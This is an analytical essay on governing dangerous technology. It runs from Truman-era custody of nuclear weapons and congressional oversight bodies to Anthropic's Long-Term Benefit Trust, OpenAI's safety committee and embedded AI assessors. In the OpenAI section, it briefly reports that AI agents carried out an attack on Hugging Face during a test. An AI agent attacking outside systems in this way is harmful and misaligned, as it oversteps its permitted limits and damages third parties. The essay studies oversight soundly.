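On 21 July 1948, a few weeks into the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Defence Secretary James Forrestal asked President Truman to give the military custody of the whole atomic stockpile. He argued that divided control could cause fatal confusion in a surprise attack, and that soldiers needed to handle a weapon before they had to use it. David Lilienthal, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, replied that only his staff had the expertise to look after the bombs safely, and that civilian control was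 a matter of principle. According to Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility* (2025), Truman told the meeting that the bomb "isn't a military weapon". He refused the request two days later.

*The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* (Wellerstein, 2012) traces the reversal of that decision through a series of small steps, rather than a single act by a later president or Congress.

| Year | What the military gained |
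|---|---|
| 1950 | 90 bomb assemblies without nuclear cores, for training |
| 1951 | A few complete weapons for Guam, which Truman transferred without first consulting the commission |
| 1953 | Enough nuclear cores to match the assemblies it already held |
| 1956 | Automatic transfer of all weapons in an emergency, even one that commanders declared themselves |
| 1959 | Full control of every weapon dispersed to bases and ships, including the most powerful |

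When Dwight Eisenhower became president in 1953, the commission held all but a few dozen of about 1,000 weapons. When he left in 1961, the military held 90% of about 18,000. The commission had mostly stopped resisting by then. Its chairman recommended in December 1954 that it keep custody of the dispersed weapons, but the commission agreed with the defence secretary that the military should have them. In 1961 the commission sent the White House its own history of the dispute, and the short version in *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15* puts the end of any concerted resistance in the spring of 1956.

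Wellerstein gives three connected reasons for the move away from civilian custody. Speed seemed more important once the Soviet Union had the bomb. Later commissioners cared less about custody than Lilienthal had. Early bombs had a removable core that civilians could keep separately, but later designs were sealed. He doesn't think the technology forced the change, because designers could have kept the parts separate if civilian custody had been the priority.

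The closest equivalent for AI would be a rule that a dangerous model can't run without something held by a second party, such as a cryptographic key. Any company or army subject to the rule would almost immediately repeat Forrestal's argument about delay, saying that its rivals could act faster. The rule would also last only as long as engineers kept designing systems that need what the second party holds.

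### Why international custody failed

In early 1946, before Congress had decided who would control the bomb at home, the State Department asked for a plan to control atomic energy worldwide. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) is known as the Acheson-Lilienthal plan because Lilienthal chaired the group that wrote it, for a committee under Dean Acheson. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied most of the technical thinking.

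The proposed international Atomic Development Authority would have owned the world's uranium and thorium mines, run the dangerous plants and licensed countries to use atomic energy for peaceful purposes. The plan relied on ownership more than on inspection. *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026) explains that an authority that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise a new threat, so it had to be "in the very forefront of technical competence". The same reasoning explains why Britain's AI Security Institute does its own research as well as testing other people's models.

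Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier and presidential adviser, to negotiate. Baruch kept most of the plan but added penalties for violators that no country could veto in the UN Security Council. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. The Soviet Union proposed a ban first and controls later, and abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission voted on Baruch's plan in December 1946.

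Historians disagree about how much Baruch's changes mattered. Summerscales reports that the Soviets had shown cautious interest in the original version. But the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control* finds no sign that they meant to negotiate seriously, and they were building their own bomb throughout. I think Baruch's terms made the plan easier to refuse, but it would probably have failed without them, because each government would have had to trust its security to a body that its main enemy might obstruct or deceive.

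The plan also depended on uranium being rare, a weakness nobody knew about in 1946. By the 1950s, prospectors had found far more of it. Controlling AI through the supply of advanced chips would similarly depend on scarcity, although building a chip factory is harder than mining uranium. *International Control of Powerful Technology* draws the more hopeful lesson from the same years that radical schemes for international control can win broad support.

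### The most powerful committee in Congress

The 1946 Act also set up the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives, to oversee the commission. All bills on atomic energy went to the committee, which the Congressional Research Service calls the only permanent joint committee of modern times with the power to handle legislation. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". From 1954 that duty also covered the Defense Department's atomic work. The committee employed about 20 staff at a time when most standing committees could have only four professionals and six clerks.

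Secrecy made these powers much greater. Stuart Symington sat on the Senate Armed Services Committee for 18 years, but he learned how many nuclear weapons the military had, and where they were, only after joining the Joint Committee in 1971. Other members of Congress couldn't dispute facts they had never seen, and few knew or cared much about the subject. When the Joint Committee was united, Congress almost always followed it, even against the president's wishes.

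Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy could intervene before a decision by the Atomic Energy Commission took effect. From 1951 the commission had to put certain plans before the committee for 30 days, which gave Congress time to block them. The requirement first applied to exchanges of secret data with other countries. Because both sides knew Congress could block a plan, the committee usually got what it wanted in private. Senators on the committee held the hearings on new commissioners, and John McCone became chairman of the commission in 1958 only after assuring them that he shared their view of how to run it.

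This closeness sometimes made the weapons safer. In late 1960 members of the committee toured NATO bases in Europe and found nuclear-armed aircraft with foreign pilots, sometimes guarded by only one American sentry. Their alarm helped persuade President Kennedy in 1962 to order electronic locks for the weapons stationed there. Officials with the same information had not acted on it, so the visit is good evidence for giving legislators access to secret sites.

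But the committee wanted nuclear power to succeed. It urged a cautious commission to expand its programmes, pushed for more civilian reactors and used legislation to start projects that the executive opposed. In a 1961 study of the committee, Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal thought that ordinary committees would have spent substantially less on atomic energy, and found that the rest of Congress had little control over it. Craig Hosmer, a committee member, complained in 1960 that nobody could tell which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the commission. Dahl's objection to a small circle making nuclear policy applies nearly as well to these elected politicians as to officials.

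By the 1970s, people living near reactors were asking about accidents and waste, and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had spent two decades defending the industry. Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 because one agency couldn't credibly both promote and regulate reactors. In 1976 the campaign group Common Cause called the Joint Committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry", and Congress abolished it in August 1977. The U.S. Code's *Information and assistance to Congressional committees* still requires officials to keep Congress fully and currently informed about nuclear energy, but they now report to whichever ordinary committees cover the subject.

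Members of the atomic energy committee supported the technology without being bribed, because their influence depended on its importance and most of them sincerely believed in it. Members of a powerful AI committee would have a similar reason to favour the growth of AI, particularly in a country worried about falling behind China. A committee created to slow AI companies down might end up urging them on. Choosing members with different interests in AI, including some who would lose from it, would reduce that risk, as would letting other committees see the same information.

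### Offices that explain technology to legislators

In 1972, Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment to study the likely effects of new technologies and explain them to legislators. The office had no authority over anyone's decisions. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, sat on its board. When it closed, it had 143 full-time staff and about 200 people in all, according to the Office of Technology Assessment (1996). Its last full annual budget was $22 million.

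In 23 years, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment produced about 750 reports and papers, on subjects from missile defence to health care. Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* records that many readers found them balanced and authoritative. Critics called them slow and expensive, and some called them biased. Conservatives particularly disliked the office's doubts about Ronald Reagan's plan to defend the country against nuclear missiles. When Republicans won both houses in 1994 and promised to shrink Congress's staff, they ended the office's funding, arguing that other bodies did the same work. It closed on 29 September 1995.

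The office kept its distance from the industries it studied, but it had few defenders when it needed them. Its reports served all of Congress, so no powerful committee depended on it the way Congress had depended on the Joint Committee for atomic secrets. Since 2002 Congress has asked its auditor, the Government Accountability Office, to do some technology assessments. The auditor had produced 16 by 2019, when it set up a science and technology team that it planned to expand from 49 analysts to 140.

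AI has revived interest in the old office. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* describes congressional staff who are told only that their boss wants to do something about AI, and who often learn about the subject from company briefings. On 29 October 2026 five members of the House, one of them a Republican, introduced a bill to bring the office back as the Congressional Office of Technology. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Seeks to Revive Congressional Technology Office* says the new office would have to answer members' requests for help within 14 days, which addresses the old complaint about slowness. It would also publish how many of each party's requests it had completed, so that members could check it for bias.

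Funding the office will be harder than agreeing on its design. Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, so it could reopen the office by funding it and appointing a board. The House tried to provide $6 million in its 2020 budget, but the final law left the money out. The new bill doesn't specify an amount, and FedScoop's *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* gives $6 million as the most recent request. That is about a sixth of the old budget, which the Foundation for American Innovation puts at $37 million in 2019 prices. It is also about what Anthropic and OpenAI together spent on lobbying in 2025, according to Transformer.

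The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, and earlier versions did not pass. A new Congress with more interest in AI might pass a later version. Tudor's *It’s Time to Bring Back Congress’s Nerd Squad* (*New Republic*, 2026) argued for reviving the office, while the Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) argued that it will last only if members keep bringing it questions. I expect some version of the office to return eventually, but probably as a small advisory team. The 1972 Act barred the office from running its own laboratories or test facilities, so unless Congress changed that rule, it would have to rely on other people's tests of AI models.

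Europe's parliamentary technology offices have survived partly because they cost less or involve legislators more closely. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989, writes short briefings that outside experts review, and both MPs and peers sit on its board. In January 2025 it published two briefings on AI in mental health care, one on its uses and one on ethics and regulation. These help a committee prepare its questions but don't assess whether a particular chatbot is safe for someone who is suicidal.

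A research institute in Karlsruhe has run the German parliament's technology assessment office under contract since 1990. The office can respond quickly when members ask. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, it published a study of what such systems could do and what they might mean for schools and universities. The office's distance from day-to-day politics protects its reputation but also lets politicians ignore its results.

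France's parliamentary office for technology assessment, created in 1983, consists of 18 deputies and 18 senators, who write the reports themselves with help from staff and scientists. They can inspect state bodies and demand documents, except on defence and state security, and can ask for the powers of a committee of inquiry if they meet resistance. In November 2024 they published a long report on AI with 18 recommendations. Five were for the international AI summit in Paris the following February, including one to put the global governance of AI under the United Nations. The summit did not do this, and Britain and the United States refused to sign even its general declaration.

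Legislators who write a report are more likely to defend it in a debate, which is an advantage of the French system, but they may be less willing to reach a conclusion that embarrasses their party. None of the three European offices can order an AI company to hand over a model for testing, so they depend heavily on published research and what companies are willing to explain.

### Committees that can keep secrets

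Intelligence committees have much closer access to what they oversee. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members, who may be MPs or peers, and examines MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. The prime minister nominates the members after consulting the leader of the opposition, and each House then appoints its own members. They come under the strictest part of the Official Secrets Act, which makes it a crime to reveal without authority anything they learn about intelligence work. Election gives members of the US Congress access to secrets without a background check, but their staff need security clearances.

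Since 2013 the British intelligence agencies have had to give Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee what it asks for unless a minister refuses. A minister can withhold sensitive information, such as a source's identity or the details of an operation, on national security grounds. Ministers can also withhold anything they would properly refuse to an ordinary select committee. The committee can't normally examine an ongoing operation. The prime minister sees its reports before Parliament does and can remove passages that would harm the agencies' work.

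In 2007 the committee found no evidence that British agencies had been complicit in America's programme of rendition, the secret transfer of prisoners between countries. In 2018, with more documents, it found 28 cases in which the agencies had suggested, planned or agreed to rendition operations proposed by others. Even then, Theresa May's government wouldn't let the committee question the officers involved at the time, and the committee ended the inquiry early in protest. Everything the committee read for its 2007 report could have been accurate, but it had no way of knowing what it hadn't seen.

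Ministers can also control when the committee publishes its reports. In October 2019 it sent the prime minister, Boris Johnson, a report on Russian interference in British politics. He did not clear it for publication until after the December election, and it came out in July 2020. When another Conservative, Julian Lewis, beat Johnson's preferred candidate for chair, the party expelled Lewis from its group in the Commons for several months. In 2025 the chair, the Labour peer Lord Beamish, complained that the committee's staff still belonged to the Cabinet Office, which is part of the government the committee oversees.

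The US Senate and House set up permanent intelligence committees in 1976 and 1977, after an investigation found that the agencies had spied on Americans and plotted to kill foreign leaders. The new committees were given the same right as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, in the same words, to be "fully and currently informed". In 2004 the Congressional Research Service suggested that those words might no longer have the same force. Unlike the Joint Committee, the intelligence committees oversee agencies whose work many other legislators care about, and presidents have been much more willing to withhold information from them.

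US law lets a president limit briefings on the most sensitive covert operations to eight leaders of Congress. In 2003 Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a briefing on a secret programme that monitored Americans' international calls without warrants. He couldn't discuss it with his staff or a lawyer. He sent the vice president a handwritten letter saying he lacked the technical and legal knowledge to evaluate the programme, and kept a sealed copy. The public learned about the programme two years later from the *New York Times*. The conditions on Rockefeller's access made it nearly useless, and a legislator who attended an AI company's private briefing alone, without a specialist, would be in much the same position.

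In March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, in an open hearing whether the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it didn't, at least not wittingly. Wyden knew from secret briefings that the agency was collecting their phone records, but he couldn't say so publicly. That June the contractor Edward Snowden leaked the evidence, and in 2015 Congress ended the bulk collection, which a few senators had tried for years to stop from the inside.

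When the Senate Intelligence Committee investigated the CIA's torture of prisoners, its staff read more than six million pages in a building provided by the agency, on computers the agency had set up. In 2014 the CIA's own inspector general found that five of its employees had improperly accessed the investigators' side of the system, and the agency's director apologised. The committee did succeed in publishing a summary of its findings that December, but only after years of argument over what the public could read. If investigators worked on an AI company's premises and equipment, the company would probably be able to see what they were looking for.

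A small committee with similar clearance could still be useful for AI. The AI Security Institute already gives the prime minister private warnings based on its tests, and most MPs and peers have no means of judging them. Nine members with their own technical staff could read the test results and tell Parliament whether the public version was fair. They should have a right to say publicly that they disagree with ministers without revealing the evidence, which Wyden had no safe way to do.

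### An auditor who belongs to Parliament

An older British office, the Comptroller and Auditor General, avoids many of these problems. Its holder leads the National Audit Office, which checks how government departments spend public money, and is by law an officer of the House of Commons. The prime minister can propose a candidate to the Commons only with the agreement of the chair of the Public Accounts Committee, who is usually an opposition MP. The auditor serves a single ten-year term, and dismissing him requires a vote of both Houses. A group of MPs approves the office's budget, so ministers can't cut its funding when they dislike a report.

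The UK's Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office, has a legal right to the documents he reasonably needs and to explanations of them. He decides what to investigate and publishes the results, and the Public Accounts Committee then questions the senior official responsible. He has about 1,000 staff, many of them qualified accountants, so he can judge what he sees. In March 2024 his office reported that 37% of the 87 government bodies that answered its survey were using AI, usually for only one or two purposes.

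The auditor can get close to a department without taking its side because he has advantages that the nuclear and intelligence committees mostly lacked. The law gives him access, so he doesn't have to please anyone to get it. He examines every department, and his importance doesn't grow when one of them succeeds. He normally publishes his work, so others can check it. He also can't question the merits of a policy, so ministers have less to fear from him and he stays out of party arguments.

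Even this arrangement works less well for secret work. In the United States, where the Government Accountability Office (GAO) does a similar job, the Congressional Research Service (2007) listed wider GAO authority over the CIA among long-proposed reforms. Auditing is also easier than testing an AI model, because accountants share standards for what makes accounts true, while researchers still disagree about what would prove an AI system safe.

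The British auditor could already examine whether the AI Security Institute gives good value for money, since it is part of the government, but he has no general right to enter a private AI company. Parliament could create a separate officer who, like the auditor, is appointed with the opposition's agreement and can be removed only by both Houses. This officer would have a legal right to inspect developers' safety records and publish the findings. The government would need peers' votes to remove the officer, which would give peers a useful part in AI oversight without asking them to assess any AI model.

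Such an officer would normally report after the event. In the United States he could do little more, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power. But the British auditor is also a "Comptroller", and the Treasury can't draw money from the government's main account until he has confirmed that Parliament authorised the spending. He doesn't judge whether the spending is wise. An AI equivalent could withhold a release certificate until a developer had completed every test the law required, leaving the regulator to judge whether the results were good enough. Like the civilian commission that held the bomb, this officer could block an action by withholding what it required, but his reasons for refusing would be much easier to check.

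## Can AI companies create trustworthy overseers of themselves?

Parliament wrote the rules that protect Britain's auditor, and ministers can't change them on their own. But when an AI company creates its own overseer, the people it will oversee write its rules. They usually decide who joins it, what it may see and how easy it is to abolish.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains why the company wanted such a body. Directors are encouraged to put stockholders' money first because stockholders elect them and can remove or sue them, and because companies often pay them in shares. Customers and suppliers can bargain for terms that protect them, but members of the public who might suffer from an AI accident have no contract with the company and nothing to bargain with. Anthropic thought the law did not yet adequately address this problem.

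Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must balance profit against the public good. They have wide freedom in how they do so, and the public can't remove them for getting it wrong. Anthropic therefore created what it called a different kind of stockholder, with votes but no money at stake.

### Seven seats and a special share

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust should have five trustees, none with a financial interest in the company. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the lawyers who drafted the trust described it as a way to fine-tune the public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, gives the current terms. The trust holds special stock, called Class T, that lets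 it elect and remove a majority of the board. The stock pays nothing and carries no vote on most other matters.

The trust has less control over that majority than this suggests. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report published by Boston 25 News in November, explains who fills the board's seven seats.

| Seats | Who fills them |
|---|---|
| Three | The trust alone |
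| One | The trust nominates a director, but the board's nominating committee must consent to any appointment or removal |
| Three | Other shareholders, with the founders holding 50.1% of the votes |

An earlier report, The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, listed four seats for the trust without mentioning the condition on the fourth. That condition matters because the founders will probably control the nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to do that committee's work, but it exempts Anthropic as a "controlled company" because the trust elects most of the board. KSL reports that Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. The trust's power over the board has therefore allowed a founder to help decide whether the trust gets its fourth director.

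Anthropic's seven founders hold their 50.1% through a company called Founder LLC, and each has one vote on how to use it. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the percentage stays the same however many new shares Anthropic sells. If the founders can't reach a majority, their votes generally follow those of ordinary shareholders. A founder who quits or sells too many shares can lose their place in Founder LLC. The special voting rights start to end when two or fewer founders or their successors remain.

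Anthropic justifies this arrangement by saying its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". Investors might otherwise force a cautious company to hurry. Anthropic warns investors that it may delay or abandon profitable opportunities for the public's benefit, as NDTV Profit notes. Ordinary shareholders can't outvote the founders to prevent this, so Financial Express treats the structure as a risk for people buying the shares. For everyone else, the greater risk is that the founders make a mistake about safety, which only the trust could correct.

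### Who appoints the trustees and who can overrule them

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust after a year-long search. Anthropic says trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors in consultation with the company. Investors therefore can't fill the trust with their allies, but nobody who represents the public helps choose the trustees either.

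Anthropic's first trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded a research centre on aligning AI systems with human intentions. By mid-2026 he had gone, and Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, counted only three trustees: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, Richard Fontaine, a national security expert, and Ben Bernanke, a former head of the Federal Reserve. Kingston thought they covered foreign policy and economic disruption well but knew less about how people might lose control of AI. In a statement published by Anthropic, Daniela Amodei welcomed Bernanke for his understanding of how economies react to shocks. Bernanke should be an excellent judge of how AI might affect employment, but he would need technical advisers to judge whether a model had passed its safety tests.

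Anthropic called its Long-Term Benefit Trust an experiment and made it possible to change. Most amendments would need the trustees' agreement, but a large enough supermajority of stockholders could alter the trust or its powers without them. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 critique, objected to the control this gave investors. Outsiders also found the rules hard to work out. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an analysis of the company's charter before it went public, concluded that Class T stock would last until the trust decided otherwise, but its author thought this reading seemed "crazy". Fortune (2026) described a paper that preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's, although a supermajority of investors could end the arrangement.

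According to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic's founders and employees can now overrule the trust together. Non-founder employees receive a class of stock that carries votes on only a few specified matters, and they receive it almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. They have less to gain personally from a higher share price than an investment fund does, but they work for the founders, and few people want to vote to stop a project they work on.

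The trust was also slow to gain a board majority. Anthropic promised in 2023 that this would happen within four years, and the trust was due to elect three of five directors by November 2024 under a schedule quoted in the 2024 critique. Anthropic announced the majority in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, became the seventh director. That was within the promised four years but 17 months behind the schedule. Kingston struggled to identify the four directors Anthropic was counting and decided that one was probably Daniela Amodei. Jay Kreps, another trust appointee, left on 22 May, so by Kingston's count the board again had three trust directors and three others.

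### If the trustees thought a planned model unsafe

Suppose Anthropic plans to train a model, the trustees come to believe it will be dangerous, and the founders disagree. The trustees could take these steps.

1. Find out about the plan. Under the 2023 terms, Anthropic must notify the trust of certain actions that could significantly alter the company or its business. A training run might not count, in which case the trustees would depend on what executives and directors told them.
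2. Give advice. Trustees advise the board and the company's leaders on reducing AI's risks, but nobody has to do what they recommend. The trust has no authority over daily management or strategy.
3. Ask directors to object. The natural place to start is the board's safety and risk committee, which consists of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. Directors use their own judgement, and at least four of the seven would have to vote to stop the run.
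4. Replace directors who refuse. The trust can do this on its own for three seats. If its three new directors vote to stop and the three elected by shareholders vote to continue, the seventh director decides, and the trust can't replace that person without the committee's consent.
5. Use the majority, if there is one. The board could cancel the run, or dismiss Dario Amodei if he went ahead anyway. The trust can't dismiss him itself. A spokesperson said so plainly in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, and the 2026 prospectus doesn't give the trust that power either.
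6. Withstand a counter-attack. The founders could ask employees to help them overrule the trust.

The trustees therefore need the seventh director's support, as well as time to find new directors while the company continues training its models. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that the trust may be unable to remove a majority of the board.

The trustees' greatest power may be their ability to draw public attention. American law gives a listed company four business days to disclose a director's departure, so the trustees could hardly replace three directors in secret, and investors and officials would want to know why. Gadinis thinks the openness expected of a listed company could restrain Anthropic as much as the rest of its structure does.

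Anthropic wanted the trustees to concentrate on extreme events, not to run the company in this way. They were to make sure, for example, that its leaders had good reason to test models for catastrophic risks rather than rush them to market. On this view, the trust does its most important work when it chooses directors, long before any emergency. Good choices might prevent a public confrontation, so outsiders would find it hard to tell an effective trust from one that did nothing.

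Anthropic has sometimes held back for the sake of safety. It restricted access to Mythos Preview, a model particularly good at cybersecurity tasks, and it says it has chosen not to build image and video generators so it can use its computers for research and safety. Anthropic presents these as its own decisions, so they are better evidence that its executives can be cautious than that the trust can restrain them.

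The trust will gain influence as the founders leave. But thezvi expects the founders' special votes to last well beyond when Anthropic thinks AI will transform the world. If so, the trust will be weakest during the years Anthropic designed it for.

### OpenAI's board and its five-day revolt

OpenAI's directors once had the direct power that Anthropic's trustees lack. A nonprofit controlled the company, and its directors had no duty to increase shareholders' profits. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* recounts that Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, joined venture capitalists and employees in pressing for his return. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and many of them held valuable equity. Altman was back within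 five days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats.

Nobody had to change the law or win a court case to reverse the board's dismissal of Altman. The board had the authority to dismiss him, but it had not prepared investors or staff and never gave them a detailed explanation. It also couldn't run an AI company without researchers. A law firm that later reviewed the dismissal found that the board had acted within its powers, though Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The firm also found that worries about product safety had not caused the dismissal. The case is strong evidence that removing a popular chief executive is hard, but it doesn't show what would happen if a board tried to stop a dangerous model and could explain why.

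That weekend Anthropic's investors and customers asked whether the same thing could happen there. Its general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it couldn't. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought it could. Israel meant to reassure people by ruling out a sudden intervention, but a strong custodian might one day need to make one.

### The conditions set by two attorneys general

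In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which the nonprofit still controls. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, could have sued to stop the change. They agreed not to after OpenAI accepted conditions on its governance.

The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. The foundation has a safety and security committee that can require safeguards and can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not the company's, though he can attend the company board's meetings.

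On paper, this committee has more power than Anthropic's trust. It can block a release without first replacing any directors, and OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before making significant changes to its governance. But the conditions required only two of the foundation's directors to stay off the company's board, so most of the people who supervise the company can also help run it.

It is unclear whether the committee was involved in OpenAI's pauses in 2026. A power to halt releases would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents carried it out during a test. To prevent the attack, the committee would have had to insist beforehand that OpenAI monitor such tests properly.

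OpenAI could also try to renegotiate. One person interviewed by Fortune said he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement, should its structure make it hard to sell shares at a good price. OpenAI would at least have to ask public officials, and in California voters elect the attorney general.

### Meta's board and Google's council

Meta's Oversight Board has the longest record of any body that a large technology company has set up to judge its own decisions. It started taking cases in 2020 and mostly reviews whether Meta was right to remove or leave up a post on Facebook or Instagram. In 2019 Meta put $130 million into a separate trust to fund the board, and in 2022 it promised another $150 million. The trust prevents Meta from immediately cutting off the board's funding after a ruling it dislikes, but the board will eventually need Meta to renew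 that funding.

The board's decisions on individual posts bind Meta unless carrying them out would break the law. Its policy recommendations are advisory, but Meta must respond to them publicly. According to the board, Meta has implemented or reported progress on about three-quarters of more than 300 recommendations. That is a respectable figure, but it includes partial progress and weights a small clarification of the rules the same as a major change.

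In 2023 the board reviewed a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his political opponents with violence. It ordered Meta to take the video down and recommended suspending his accounts for at least six months. Meta removed the video, as it had to, but refused to suspend his accounts.

Meta also makes its largest decisions without the board. In January 2025 it announced the end of its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech. Three months later, when the changes were already in force, the board complained that Meta had acted hastily and had not said whether it had studied their effects on human rights.

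An AI company could create a board like Meta's Oversight Board to hear complaints from users whose accounts the company had closed or whose requests its model had wrongly refused. Such a board would be useful, but easy for the company to accept. Restoring one post costs Meta almost nothing, whereas a developer that cancelled a frontier model could lose billions of dollars and its lead over competitors.

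In March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outside experts to advise it on AI ethics. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, who led the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. The employees had a reasonable complaint about how Google had chosen the council, but instead of choosing better members, Google dissolved it nine days after announcing it.

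### Assessors inside the company

Trustees and board committees can't act on dangers they don't know about. They could learn about some of them from embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside an AI company with agreed access to its systems and staff. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting such assessors. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and that evaluators would have "employee-like access".

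METR has already reported one awkward finding for Anthropic. The company was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026). Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and the company ended the day worth $1.75 trillion. At the opening bell, Amodei promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. Without figures like METR's, outsiders would have little way to check whether he was keeping that promise.

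Investors will watch the same figures for different reasons. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's central business plan is to have its AI improve its successors, and the company expects to lose to rivals if this fails. An assessor who recommended slowing that work would be asking the company to risk its main plan.

OpenAI announced its own programme in November. Staff from four AI safety and research organisations would become embedded assessors, with access to some internal models, training processes and employees. They may publish their findings after OpenAI redacts confidential information. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said assessors would have deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking safety claims.

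WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reported that several researchers thought this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research, one of the four, said that its assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. This is a serious restriction because employees can tell an assessor about problems that nobody has written down, and an employee worried about safety may not speak up if the company will hear about the conversation first.

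OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and there is a process for getting a statement from OpenAI about things they learn informally. Companies have good reasons to protect trade secrets and the security of their models, which justify vetting assessors and controlling what they publish more than they justify controlling whom they talk to.

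The dispute became more bitter because OpenAI had dismissed three safety employees, who said afterwards that they feared the company was retreating from its promise. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two outside organisations that investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI now wanted to abandon quietly. Dismissed employees may have grievances, but the published terms support his main point, since ordinary employees don't need approval to talk to their colleagues.

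An assessor that needs a company's fees has a reason to avoid upsetting it, just as METR's unpaid investigators had to think about being invited back. Financial auditors have a similar conflict of interest, but the law requires large companies to have audits and punishes auditors who sign false ones. Some states now require outside audits for AI developers too, but OpenAI can end its embedded programme whenever it likes.

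### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, each company would police itself through internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. Trump said he would also name someone to oversee the accord.

These layers could reinforce one another if they worked. Staff would find a problem, the auditor would check that the staff had dealt with it, the board committee would hear about it from both, and a public official would know if the committee did nothing. But the first three would normally depend on the company, because it employs the staff and hires the auditor, and its shareholders usually elect the board. The public official would depend on a president who has promised not to "stifle" AI.

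The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Signing it may still have some legal effect, because American law punishes companies that deceive customers or investors. A company that falsely claimed to have an independent audit could face legal penalties, though it could avoid them by openly leaving the accord.

### Has any of these bodies stopped its company?

Meta's Oversight Board has clearly constrained the company, which regularly restores or removes posts because the board orders it to. OpenAI's old board removed the chief executive, but he returned five days later. Anthropic's trust, OpenAI's safety committee and embedded assessors are not known to have prevented any training run or release that the company wanted. Google dissolved its council before it could act.

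This record partly reflects how new some of these bodies are. OpenAI's committee has had its present powers for only about a year, and the company's embedded assessors have barely started. An overseer can also succeed without anyone noticing, because executives who expect it to object may drop a plan before proposing it. Companies could make their overseers' influence easier to judge by publicly reporting each time an overseer objected to a training run or release and how the company responded. This wouldn't require them to reveal how the model worked.

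Boards and trustees would probably be stronger in a dispute if the law backed them. The OpenAI conditions are a modest example, because officials used their existing power over charities to protect a committee that the company might otherwise have weakened. A legislature could do the same for every frontier developer by requiring a safety committee that executives can't dismiss, giving assessors a right to speak to staff in private, and requiring the company to tell a regulator when it overrules the committee or the assessors.

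## Would overseers chosen by lot, or appointed to speak for future people, do better?

Unlike peers, regulators and company trustees, people chosen by lot don't owe their positions to anyone. Commissioners who speak for future generations still need someone to appoint them, but the law requires them to defend people who can't yet vote, lobby or buy shares.

### How selection by lot works

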